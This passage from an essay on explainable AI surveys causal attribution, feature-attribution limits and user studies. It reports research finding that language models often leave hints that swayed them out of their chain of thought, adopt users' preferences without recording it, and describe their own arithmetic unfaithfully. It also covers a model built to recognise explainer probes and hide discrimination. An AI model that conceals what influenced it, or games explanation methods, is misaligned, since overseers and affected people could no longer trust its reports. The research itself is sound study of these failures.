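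Lee and colleagues set three conditions for an explanation. It must give no credit to a variable that could not have affected the outcome. It must give some credit whenever a method that meets the first condition could detect a cause. It must also give more credit to unusual causes. Lightning and oxygen are both necessary for a forest fire, for example, but people name the lightning because oxygen is always there. Lee and colleagues prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three conditions, apart from exceptional cases where positive and negative effects exactly cancel.

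They also compared the three kinds of Shapley value on pictures of coloured digits, in which colour was strongly correlated with the digit. One classifier saw the colours and another saw only greyscale copies, but the observational values were identical for both. The interventional values correctly gave colour no credit in the greyscale classifier, but they gave it some credit when the colour classifier identified a 0, although every 0 was white and changing its hue had no effect. The estimated range for the counterfactual values included zero in those cases.

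Comparing each case with a random one will not suit everyone who asks why. The Titanic widow may want to compare her husband with a man who got a lifeboat seat on the other side of the ship. A more general version of the query partly addresses this by including what the listener already knows. If someone with asthma ends up in hospital after a hard workout, his doctor, who knows about the asthma, needs to hear about the workout, while his gym partner, who saw the workout, needs to hear about the asthma.

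### When nobody knows the causal graph

Most of these methods depend on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and critics can reasonably object that nobody has one for most real problems. Data alone often isn't enough to determine the graph. Flaxman and colleagues give an example where two variables, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.6. On FADO's scale, the effect of X on Y is 1.2 if X causes Y and zero if Y causes X. If the data is normally distributed, it would look the same in both cases. If both seem equally likely, the best compromise estimate is 0.6, which is wrong in either case.

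The problem is worse for single events. Lee and colleagues prove that when all the variables are yes-or-no, records of what happened provide no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. The answer in Alice's case depended mostly on the assumption that the shot never causes flu. Even a perfect trial could not rule out that the 1 per cent who caught flu after the shot would have stayed healthy without it.

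This is a strong objection to methods that promise to find causes automatically. It is much weaker as a reason to rely on ordinary counterfactual explanations for advice, because they make a causal assumption too. Telling the loan applicant that she needs a salary of $100,000 assumes that a raise would leave her savings unchanged. If her savings rise by a share s of any raise, the raise she needs is:

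25,000 / (1 + 5s)

This is $25,000 if s is zero, about $16,700 if s is 0.1, and $10,000 if s is 0.3. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and her savings fall by a tenth of the raise, she needs $50,000. A lender that doesn't know s could at least give her a range, or recommend a raise that would be enough in most of the likely cases. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites later work by Karimi and others that uses probabilities in this way when causal knowledge is imperfect.

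Causal knowledge can also come from testimony, as it did in the Titanic inquiry, or from experiments. Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on a laboratory device in which researchers could set each light separately and so knew what affected what. FADO gave its largest estimate, 0.92, to a sensor that had no effect on the outcome. A standard statistical adjustment using the known causal graph estimated the same effect at 0.03.

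A bank can find out how its own model responds to an input without a causal graph of the world. The objection therefore doesn't apply to most input-output explanations, as long as nobody presents them as explanations of why people default on loans.

### When the model is one of the causes

Explaining a weather model's forecast is separate from explaining the rain, because the forecast does not cause the rain. A lender's model is different because its output helps cause the lender to refuse a loan. An input-output explanation of that model describes one step in what led to the refusal, from late payments to predicted risk. Lee and colleagues similarly include the classifier's prediction in the causal diagram for their image experiments, as an event with its own causes.

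Whether explaining the model helps explain what happened therefore depends on which outcome someone is asking about. The model did not cause the late payments that came before the refusal, but it could help cause later ones. If the applicant needed the loan to repair the van she uses for work, the refusal might cost her income and lead her to miss payments on another debt. Explaining those missed payments would require explaining the model.

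We can usually test whether a model helped cause a person's outcome by asking, as with the imaginary second ship, whether a different input would have changed that outcome. The test fails when two reasons are each sufficient for the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a low score or is on its blacklist, and an applicant has both problems. Correcting an error in her income would raise her score, but the bank would still refuse her. Removing her from the blacklist alone would not help either. As with the rain and the sprinkler, we have to change both to see that either matters. If the bank tells her about only one problem, she could fix it, reapply and be refused again.

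## Must an explanation match what the model computed?

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to the person who receives it. If a bank writes to an applicant that late payments lowered her score, she will probably believe it, because she knows that lenders care about late payments. She would find the letter just as believable if the model had ignored her late payments and relied on her postcode, and reading it carefully wouldn't reveal the difference. To test whether the explanation is faithful, somebody has to change the late payments in her file, or something inside the model, and see whether the score changes as the letter implies.

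The main views of explanation differ on how closely an explanation must match what the model computed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want it to match the model at every layer. Van Fraassen accepts an incomplete answer as long as it is true. Babic and colleagues think a justification need not report what caused the decision.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models show the gap between faithfulness and plausibility clearly because they can describe their own working in fluent prose. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the step from Dallas to Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. In this path, features (patterns of internal activity) for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handled only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number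 ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path is enough on its own, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. This account is partly right, because the model did use the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the researchers found that it had estimated instead of carrying the 1. They also traced the answer within this longer conversation and found the same paths, so the wording of the question had not made the model switch methods.

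An experiment on a different task supports their account of the last digit. The model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. To predict the year, it used the same feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, apparently because it was adding the volume number to a year near the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

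Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation differs from its method because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, mostly written by people who carry the one. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced correct answers, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

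The model's reply is sound arithmetic and would satisfy anyone who only wanted to check that 95 is correct. It is less useful for predicting the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a model whose estimate is too high could get 105.

The model gave this account after it had already answered. Many newer systems, called reasoning models, write out their steps before answering, in a text known as a chain of thought. This text can be part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier steps as input when it produces later ones. That makes the text more likely to be faithful but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model whose written steps matched its internal ones when a problem required the square root of 0.64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the written steps sometimes included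 a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model. The steps looked like ordinary mathematical working in both cases.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out requirements for a faithful chain of thought. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and the text must disclose every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, meaning correct by the relevant standards, though they accept that this is not a strict requirement. Soundness fits less well with faithfulness, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound.

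In one example, a model is asked to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the longest side is 16, but in the next step it uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33 rather than 30, so the model must have done some of the computation outside the text.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and estimated that 21.7 per cent had a method or safety argument that depended on the written reasoning being faithful. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

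Researchers usually measure omissions by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without the hint, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint this way. The hint appeared in only 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

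*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint moved that answer to the top of the list, and the other five were in words. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models.

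| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
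| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the reasoning left out the influence in about 30 per cent of cases. The rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The largest disagreement is over the professor's hint, perhaps because a model can mention her opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Young also found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These numbers are therefore not fixed properties of a model. The evidence that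 models often omit an influence is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

Whether a user learns about the hint also depends on which text they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which seems to use much of the same data, searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. A user who saw only the final answer would have learned of the hint about a third of the time. In the other cases, they would not know why the model chose its answer, though the omission is not necessarily concealment, since people expect a short answer to a multiple-choice question.

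Hints in exam questions are rather artificial. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, studied something closer to ordinary use, where a model learns about a user's views and adjusts its answer to suit them. In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives evidence of the user's politics. The evidence appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's emails. It either states the preference or leaves the model to infer it. For each of 15 open-weight models, the researchers calculated:

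unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and V is the share of those answers for which the reasoning records a decision to tailor the response. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records such a decision for 60 per cent of them, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of all answers.

Every model recorded the decision more often when the evidence was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when the preference was explicit. Models adopted the preference without recording the decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the evidence came from a tool. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source reduced this gap in seven models but widened it in four. Some answers presumably matched the user's preference by chance, so an unrecorded match doesn't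 always mean that the preference influenced the answer. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on written reasoning to oversee systems that read emails and documents on their own.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can fail these tests because it is incomplete, even if it is faithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts, and a written account has to compress it. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Giving models more computation for answering raised the rate at which they mentioned hints, to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. An unmentioned hint can also affect the answer through the written steps, for example by changing which considerations the model writes about.

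An omission from a model's stated reasoning does not prove that the rest is false. How much the omission matters depends on what is missing. A doctor reading a model's reasons for a diagnosis can do without most of the arithmetic, but she needs to know if the model simply copied a colleague's guess from the patient's notes.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

People can draw false conclusions from a correctly calculated feature attribution, even though it comes from a formula rather than a language model's prose. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result about every method with two properties that researchers usually count as advantages. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

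Write φⱼ(f, x) for the attribution of feature j when model f receives input x. The properties are:

completeness: Σⱼ φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

linearity: if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then φⱼ(f, x) = φⱼ(fⱼ, xⱼ)

Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a comparison group. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

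Suppose two invented lenders score applicants only on income, with straight lines between the values in this table:

| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 20 | 80 |
| £30,000 | 60 | 60 |
| £40,000 | 80 | 20 |

Half of the comparison group earns £20,000 and half earns £40,000, so the average score is 50 at both lenders. An applicant earning £30,000 scores 60. Income is the only feature, so its attribution must be 60 − 50 = +10 at both lenders, by completeness. But a £5,000 raise would increase her score to 70 at lender A and reduce it to 40 at lender B. Adding another feature would not necessarily make the attributions for income differ. If both lenders also gave five points for each year in a job, income's attribution would still be +10 at both, by linearity.

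The theorem concerns someone who uses only the attributions to choose between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a given input, such as "a raise would help" and "a raise would hurt". Specificity is her lowest chance of being right across all the models where a raise would help, and sensitivity is her lowest chance across all those where it would hurt. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that:

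specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the applicant sees an attribution of +10 and guesses "help" with probability p, she is right with probability p at lender A and 1 − p at lender B. Her average accuracy across the two lenders is 1/2 whatever p is, so she would do just as well by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

The proof also assumes that the comparison group includes some cases outside the range of changes the applicant is considering, and that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces joined wherever necessary, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. Under these conditions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near her income. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution might therefore not increase the output, and changing a feature with an attribution of zero might still affect it. The Titanic passenger's class was a simple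 example, since it counted against him even though second class would have been worse.

This result covers the worst case, so attributions could still be informative about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did well on images, though these were a hard test because each pixel counted as a separate feature.

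Attributions can still be correct under the theorem. The +10, for example, correctly compares the applicant with the group. For a linear model, one can also work out a feature's weight from its attribution and its distance from the average. The theorem doesn't affect anyone who can rerun the model with a different income, as a lender can do to check a counterfactual explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such runs are necessary. To detect whether a model is sensitive to one feature, the chance of success after n random tests is:

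1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here δ is the range of changes to test, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L limits how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five tests give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a similar result. A bank could easily do this many runs, but an applicant usually can't run the model even once.

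### When the explainer has something to gain

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the risk also depends on who supplies the explanation. They distinguish cooperative settings, where the people giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing (as when a developer examines her own model for faults), from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. For example, a bank may want to avoid complaints, while an applicant wants to know whether she has grounds for one.

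Post hoc methods leave many choices open, as Babic and Cohen also noted, so they can produce very different explanations of the same decision. This is a technical nuisance in a cooperative setting, where the developer can try several methods. But in an adversarial setting, a bank can choose the explanation that suits it, and the applicant can't prove that another would have been better.

Lender A could mislead the applicant without saying anything false. Her income adds 40 points to her score when she is compared with customers who earn £20,000, but takes away 20 when she is compared with customers who earn £40,000. If the lender didn't want to defend its income rule, it could use the poorer group and tell her that her income counted in her favour. A check against the model would confirm the figure, so faithfulness alone does not protect her.

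A company can also build its model so that explanations of its decisions look innocent. LIME and some versions of SHAP explain a decision by running the model on artificial variations of a real case. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can learn to recognise these artificial inputs and make fair decisions on them, while still discriminating against real people. The explanation is then accurate for the artificial inputs but not for real applicants.

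The distinction seems right, but it applies more to particular questions than to whole relationships. A bank and an applicant both benefit from correcting a clerk's mistake about the applicant's income, so she has little reason to distrust a letter that reports the figure on file. She has much more reason to distrust the bank's explanation of why it treated her differently from her neighbour.

### Explanations as idealised models

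The best reply to the demand for strict faithfulness comes from the philosophy of science. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to what he calls the rationalisation objection, which Rudin and Babic had both raised. According to this objection, a method such as LIME can't give people much understanding of the original model, because it computes something quite different and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both facts about LIME but denies that the conclusion follows.

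Scientists often learn about the world from models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law is:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its quantity n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The theory behind it treats molecules as if they did not attract one another and took up almost no space. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law still come to understand something about gases.

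According to Fleisher, such idealisations make a model simple enough to follow and show which factors can safely be ignored. They can also isolate one pattern among many. For example, biologists have explained why vampire bats share food using a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Neither assumption is true of bats, but the simplified model makes it easier to see how an animal can gain from feeding others that will later feed it.

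He argues that LIME works in the same way. In one well-known case, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. Although LIME misrepresented the classifier as a simple weighted sum and greyed out everything it treated as unimportant, the developers still learned something true and useful. Mittelstadt and colleagues had also compared these methods to approximations in physics, but to warn that borrowers would not know where the approximation fails. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that intentional distortions are common in the natural sciences, and tries to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

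Fleisher argues convincingly against requiring an explanation to match the model's computation perfectly. Even Anthropic's account of the addition leaves out most of what the model did, and only a full record of its calculations would leave out nothing. Barez and colleagues likewise think a chain of thought could be faithful without describing every internal computation.

But physicists know roughly when the attraction between molecules becomes important, and they have a more accurate equation for those conditions. We often lack similar knowledge about post hoc explanations. When LIME gives a feature no weight, usually nobody has checked separately that the feature can be ignored. Fleisher says that we should judge these explanations as we judge scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. He claims that nothing prevents them from meeting this standard in principle,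 but he concedes that many current uses may not meet it, partly because LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same decision.

An idealisation must also preserve a real pattern of cause and effect. "Carried the 1" is simple and leads to the right sum, but any other correct method of addition would lead to the same sum. It doesn't help predict what would happen if someone altered the model's estimate of the sum's size, so it can't be defended as an idealisation.

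Whether a partly false explanation is good enough depends on how its recipient intends to use it. Fleisher's reply succeeds for a developer looking for faults. If LIME highlights snow, she can test the classifier on a husky standing in snow, and if the lead is false, she will have lost only an afternoon.

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a more accurate explanation, but only for the changes she might make. A linear approximation of the model could correctly predict the effect of a £2,000 raise and be badly wrong about a £15,000 one. The lender can check the prediction by running the altered application through the model before sending the letter. If it does, she has no reason to care that the approximation fails for people unlike her.

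The reply fails for someone who wants to contest a decision, although Fleisher does not draw this conclusion. He expects post hoc methods to help institutions give people accurate reasons. But he also says that a lender that tells an applicant it refused her because of her low income respects her right to an explanation only if her income was the real reason. An approximation that is right about 95 of 100 similar applicants can't guarantee that. If she is one of the other five, she would spend her appeal arguing about her income while the real reason went unchallenged.

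The case for idealised explanations also fails for an auditor looking for influences that a model's developers did not intend or would prefer not to discuss. Idealising means leaving out whatever seems unimportant for the purpose at hand, but the auditor needs to find what others have left out. She could accept a simplified account of how the model weighs income and debt, but not one that omitted race because its average effect was small.

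## What different people ask, and whether explanations help them

Arguments about explanation rest partly on claims about how people behave. Wachter and colleagues expected rejected applicants to be able to act on a counterfactual, and Rudin expected judges to object to a bad rule if they could read it. To test these claims, researchers have to ask people what they want to know about a model, give them an answer and measure what changes.

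### Who asks

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers of early expert systems such as MYCIN wanted explanations for testing the programs, while users wanted a reason to trust the advice. The programs could print the rules they had applied, but developers often found the printouts hard to follow, and experts in the subject did not recognise the reasoning as like their own.

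Writing about the neural networks of 2018, Preece and colleagues described four communities. Developers wanted reliable applications and theorists wanted to understand the networks, so both looked mainly at how a system worked inside. Ethicists (including lawyers, journalists and policymakers) and users cared more about what it did. These four groups were a fair picture of the field at the time, but they are too broad to help much in choosing an explanation. In one of the paper's examples, an insurance company uses an AI tool to decide whom to cover and at what price. The employee who runs the tool, the company's director and the client all count as users, although the director may have commercial reasons for not telling the client how the tool sets the price.

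People ask different questions largely because they can act on different things. The developer of a lender's model can change it, so she wants to know what produced a bad score. A loan officer can't change the model but can overrule it, so he wants to know whether a particular score is a mistake. A manager deciding whether to keep the model and an auditor deciding whether to object to it need to know how it treats thousands of applicants. The applicant can only change her own circumstances, complain or go to another lender.

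People who need explanations start with different knowledge. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field where people use the model. Doctors and bankers get the reverse ratings, auditors are rated in the middle on both, and patients and customers are rated low on both. The low rating for customers overlooks that a loan applicant usually knows more about her own finances than anyone at the bank. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) avoids this problem by describing what people know separately from what they need, and by counting personal knowledge as one kind of knowledge.

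Finally, the same mistake harms the applicant and the lender to different degrees. If the lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, she may lose the house she wanted to buy, while the lender loses the profit on one loan. The loan officer will probably never learn of the mistake, because she never gets the chance to repay. He does find out when borrowers default, so he has much more reason to ask why the model approved them than why it turned others away.

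### The questions in the Question Bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, tried to collect users' questions from industry. They listed the questions that existing XAI methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, showing them the questions on cards and asking which ones came up in their products. The result was the XAI Question Bank, which Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe as more than 50 questions in nine categories, based on 16 applications. The table applies each category to a lender's model.

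| Category | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Data | Where did the training data come from, and which borrowers are missing from it? |
| Output | What should I do with this score? |
| Performance | What kinds of mistake does the model make? |
| How | What is its overall logic? |
| Why | Why did this applicant get this score? |
| Why not | Why didn't she get a score above the limit? |
| What if | What would her score be if she earned £5,000 more? |
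| How to be that | What would have to change for the model to approve her? |
| How to still be this | How far could an approved applicant's income fall before the model refused him? |

The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions at the top, and users of every product asked them, typically after a surprising result. The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, partly because they thought an accuracy figure would mean little to most users. Questions about changing the inputs, including "how to be that", also ranked low, and the designers could recall users asking only three such questions.

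This last result probably reflects who the users were more than the value of counterfactual explanations. Most of the products helped professionals analyse data or make decisions about other people and things. Somebody refused a loan would presumably rank "how to be that" much higher. The designers, who all worked for the same company, were also speaking for users who took no part in the study. The Question Bank is therefore better evidence of the range of questions than of how common each one is.

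Some of the questions were about the world rather than the model. One designer worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know why a delivery would be late to decide what to do next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might solve a smaller problem. They were asking for an outcome explanation, which a feature attribution would provide only if the model's features happened to match the real causes of the delay.

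Another designer complained that LIME might give boot cut as the reason a pair of trousers wouldn't sell, when she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made any difference. Of the 170 questions that Liao and colleagues recorded in the interviews, 46 fitted none of the Question Bank's nine categories. About half of these were specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The rest included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant and what other people's experiences with it had been.

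In a follow-up, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, matched types of question to XAI methods. For example, a feature attribution can answer "why", and a counterfactual can answer "how to be that". This is a sensible place to start, but Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* that a simple matching is not enough, because one property of a method may serve several needs and one need may depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. They also cite a study of companies by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of these methods were machine learning engineers checking their own models.

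### One COVID-19 model

In *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021) followed one medical model for six months while a Nordic start-up developed it. The product, which they call LungX, looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. It drew boxes around suspicious areas, scored how many of 12 lung zones the disease had affected, and gave each patient a colour to show how urgent the case was.

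The developers wanted explanations to help them find weaknesses in the model and its data. They used the boxes to check whether the model was finding the right parts of an X-ray, and dropped two of the six abnormalities it was supposed to detect because it wasn't reliable enough on them. A doctor who labelled X-rays for the company wanted to know the thresholds at which the model classified a finding as abnormal, so she could weigh its output against her own judgement. The chief executive worried about who would be liable for a wrong decision, which he couldn't learn from any explanation of the model.

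Doctors' needs could also differ. The product owner expected a radiologist to find common abnormalities quickly without help and to mainly want a fast score. A junior doctor in an emergency department might need help to find the abnormality at all. One of the company's doctors said she could ask a colleague why he had diagnosed pneumonia, but "I can't really ask the network".

Gerlings and colleagues conclude that people who work closely with a model need more accurate explanations, while patients may need simpler ones, even if these are less accurate. The conclusion about patients is weak because no hospital had used LungX yet and the evidence came from nine interviews with seven of the company's employees. No patients or hospital managers took part. A patient who only wants reassurance may be happy with a rough explanation, but a patient who suspects that a doctor followed a wrong prediction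 needs accuracy as much as the developer does.

### People change roles

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of the research, found that people usually sort audiences by expertise or by role. Both methods assume that a person stays in one group. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) points to contrary evidence from interviews that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported in *Explainable AI*. Nearly all of the 18 professionals they interviewed, who had experience of AI or autonomous systems, had worked in more than one role. Some had moved from psychology into building systems, and some developers had been users. The interviewees also took up other people's points of view, often because they had to explain a system to a commander, a customer or a colleague.

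The explanations people wanted sometimes overlapped across roles and differed among people with the same job title. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. One said, "I don't care much about the details of the algorithms." People asked more often about the data behind a system and the situations in which it failed. Many preferred to change the inputs and see what happened, or to question a developer in person.

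All 18 participants had postgraduate degrees, and several could call the engineers who had built their systems. A refused applicant normally can't do that, so the study doesn't show that she would be equally happy without an explanation. But it does weaken the case for any fixed table of audiences. A developer checking her own model for discrimination needs what an auditor needs, but if her bank refuses her a mortgage, she needs what any other applicant needs. It seems better to start from the question someone is asking and what she could do with the answer, and to treat her job only as a clue.

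### Readable models and missed mistakes

An explanation can please people, increase their trust in a model, improve their understanding of it or lead to better decisions. Several experiments have found one of these effects without another.

In one of the largest such studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula, including the weight on each feature, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. A further group had no model. All versions of the model made the same predictions, apart from one unusual case, so any difference in behaviour among the people who had a model should have come from how the researchers presented it.

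For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, so the readable model did improve understanding in one sense. Participants then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. On ordinary apartments, they followed the readable two-feature model no more closely than the opaque eight-feature one, although the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped. They rated their confidence in the readable model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not clearly reappear in the second experiment.

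The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was much too high. People who saw the formula had the information needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than people who saw the model as a black box. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

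One possible reason is that the formula gave people too much to look at. The fourth experiment supports this, because the difference almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far they moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

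Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the final one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. But people who saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartment for themselves.

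These results count against the idea that people will notice a model's mistakes as long as they can read it. They are less of a problem for Rudin's recommendation to use readable models in court. The participants were members of the public making a series of quick estimates, whereas a lawyer could spend days studying a short list of rules and asking experts about it. The experiment is probably closer to the work of a loan officer with a queue of applications.

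### Better decisions or more agreement

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the model in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people alone identified deceptive hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time, and the model alone did so 87.0 per cent of the time. People with the model's help reached 74.6 per cent, which was better than they did alone but worse than the model did without them.

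Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and a confidence score, and others saw both of these and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported an answer. For the exam questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

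On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

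The overall figures concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and exam questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In other words, people became more likely to agree with it. The arithmetic is:

team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here, a is the share of cases the model gets right, r is how often people are also right in those cases, and c is how often they correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 42 of 50 reviews. In an invented example, people without explanations accept 40 of its right answers and correct 4 of its 8 mistakes, so they get 44 reviews right. With explanations, they accept 41 right answers and correct 3 mistakes, which also gives 44.

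This matters a good deal when people are judging loan applications rather than reviews. If the model is right 84 per cent of the time, accepting one percentage point more of its correct answers offsets, in overall accuracy, missing about five percentage points more of its mistakes. With a more accurate model, the same gain offsets even more missed mistakes. An explanation that only made loan officers trust the model more could therefore raise their average accuracy while making them less likely to notice when it had wrongly refused an applicant.

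The book reviews were an exception. People who saw an explanation corrected more of the model's mistakes there, perhaps because the mistakes were easy to spot and made people more careful. The model was weak by current standards and answered only 65 per cent of the exam questions correctly. People might behave differently with a much stronger model, and they would have fewer mistakes to correct.

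Participants were more likely to rate the AI's help as useful when it came with an explanation, but their accuracy was about the same as when they saw only the answer and confidence. The explanations were prepared by a person and included the case for the other answer when the model was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw an explanation rated the help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the answer and confidence. The figures were 65 and 49 per cent on the book reviews, and 63 and 45 per cent on the exam questions. A company that tested its explanations with a satisfaction survey would have wrongly concluded that they improved people's decisions.

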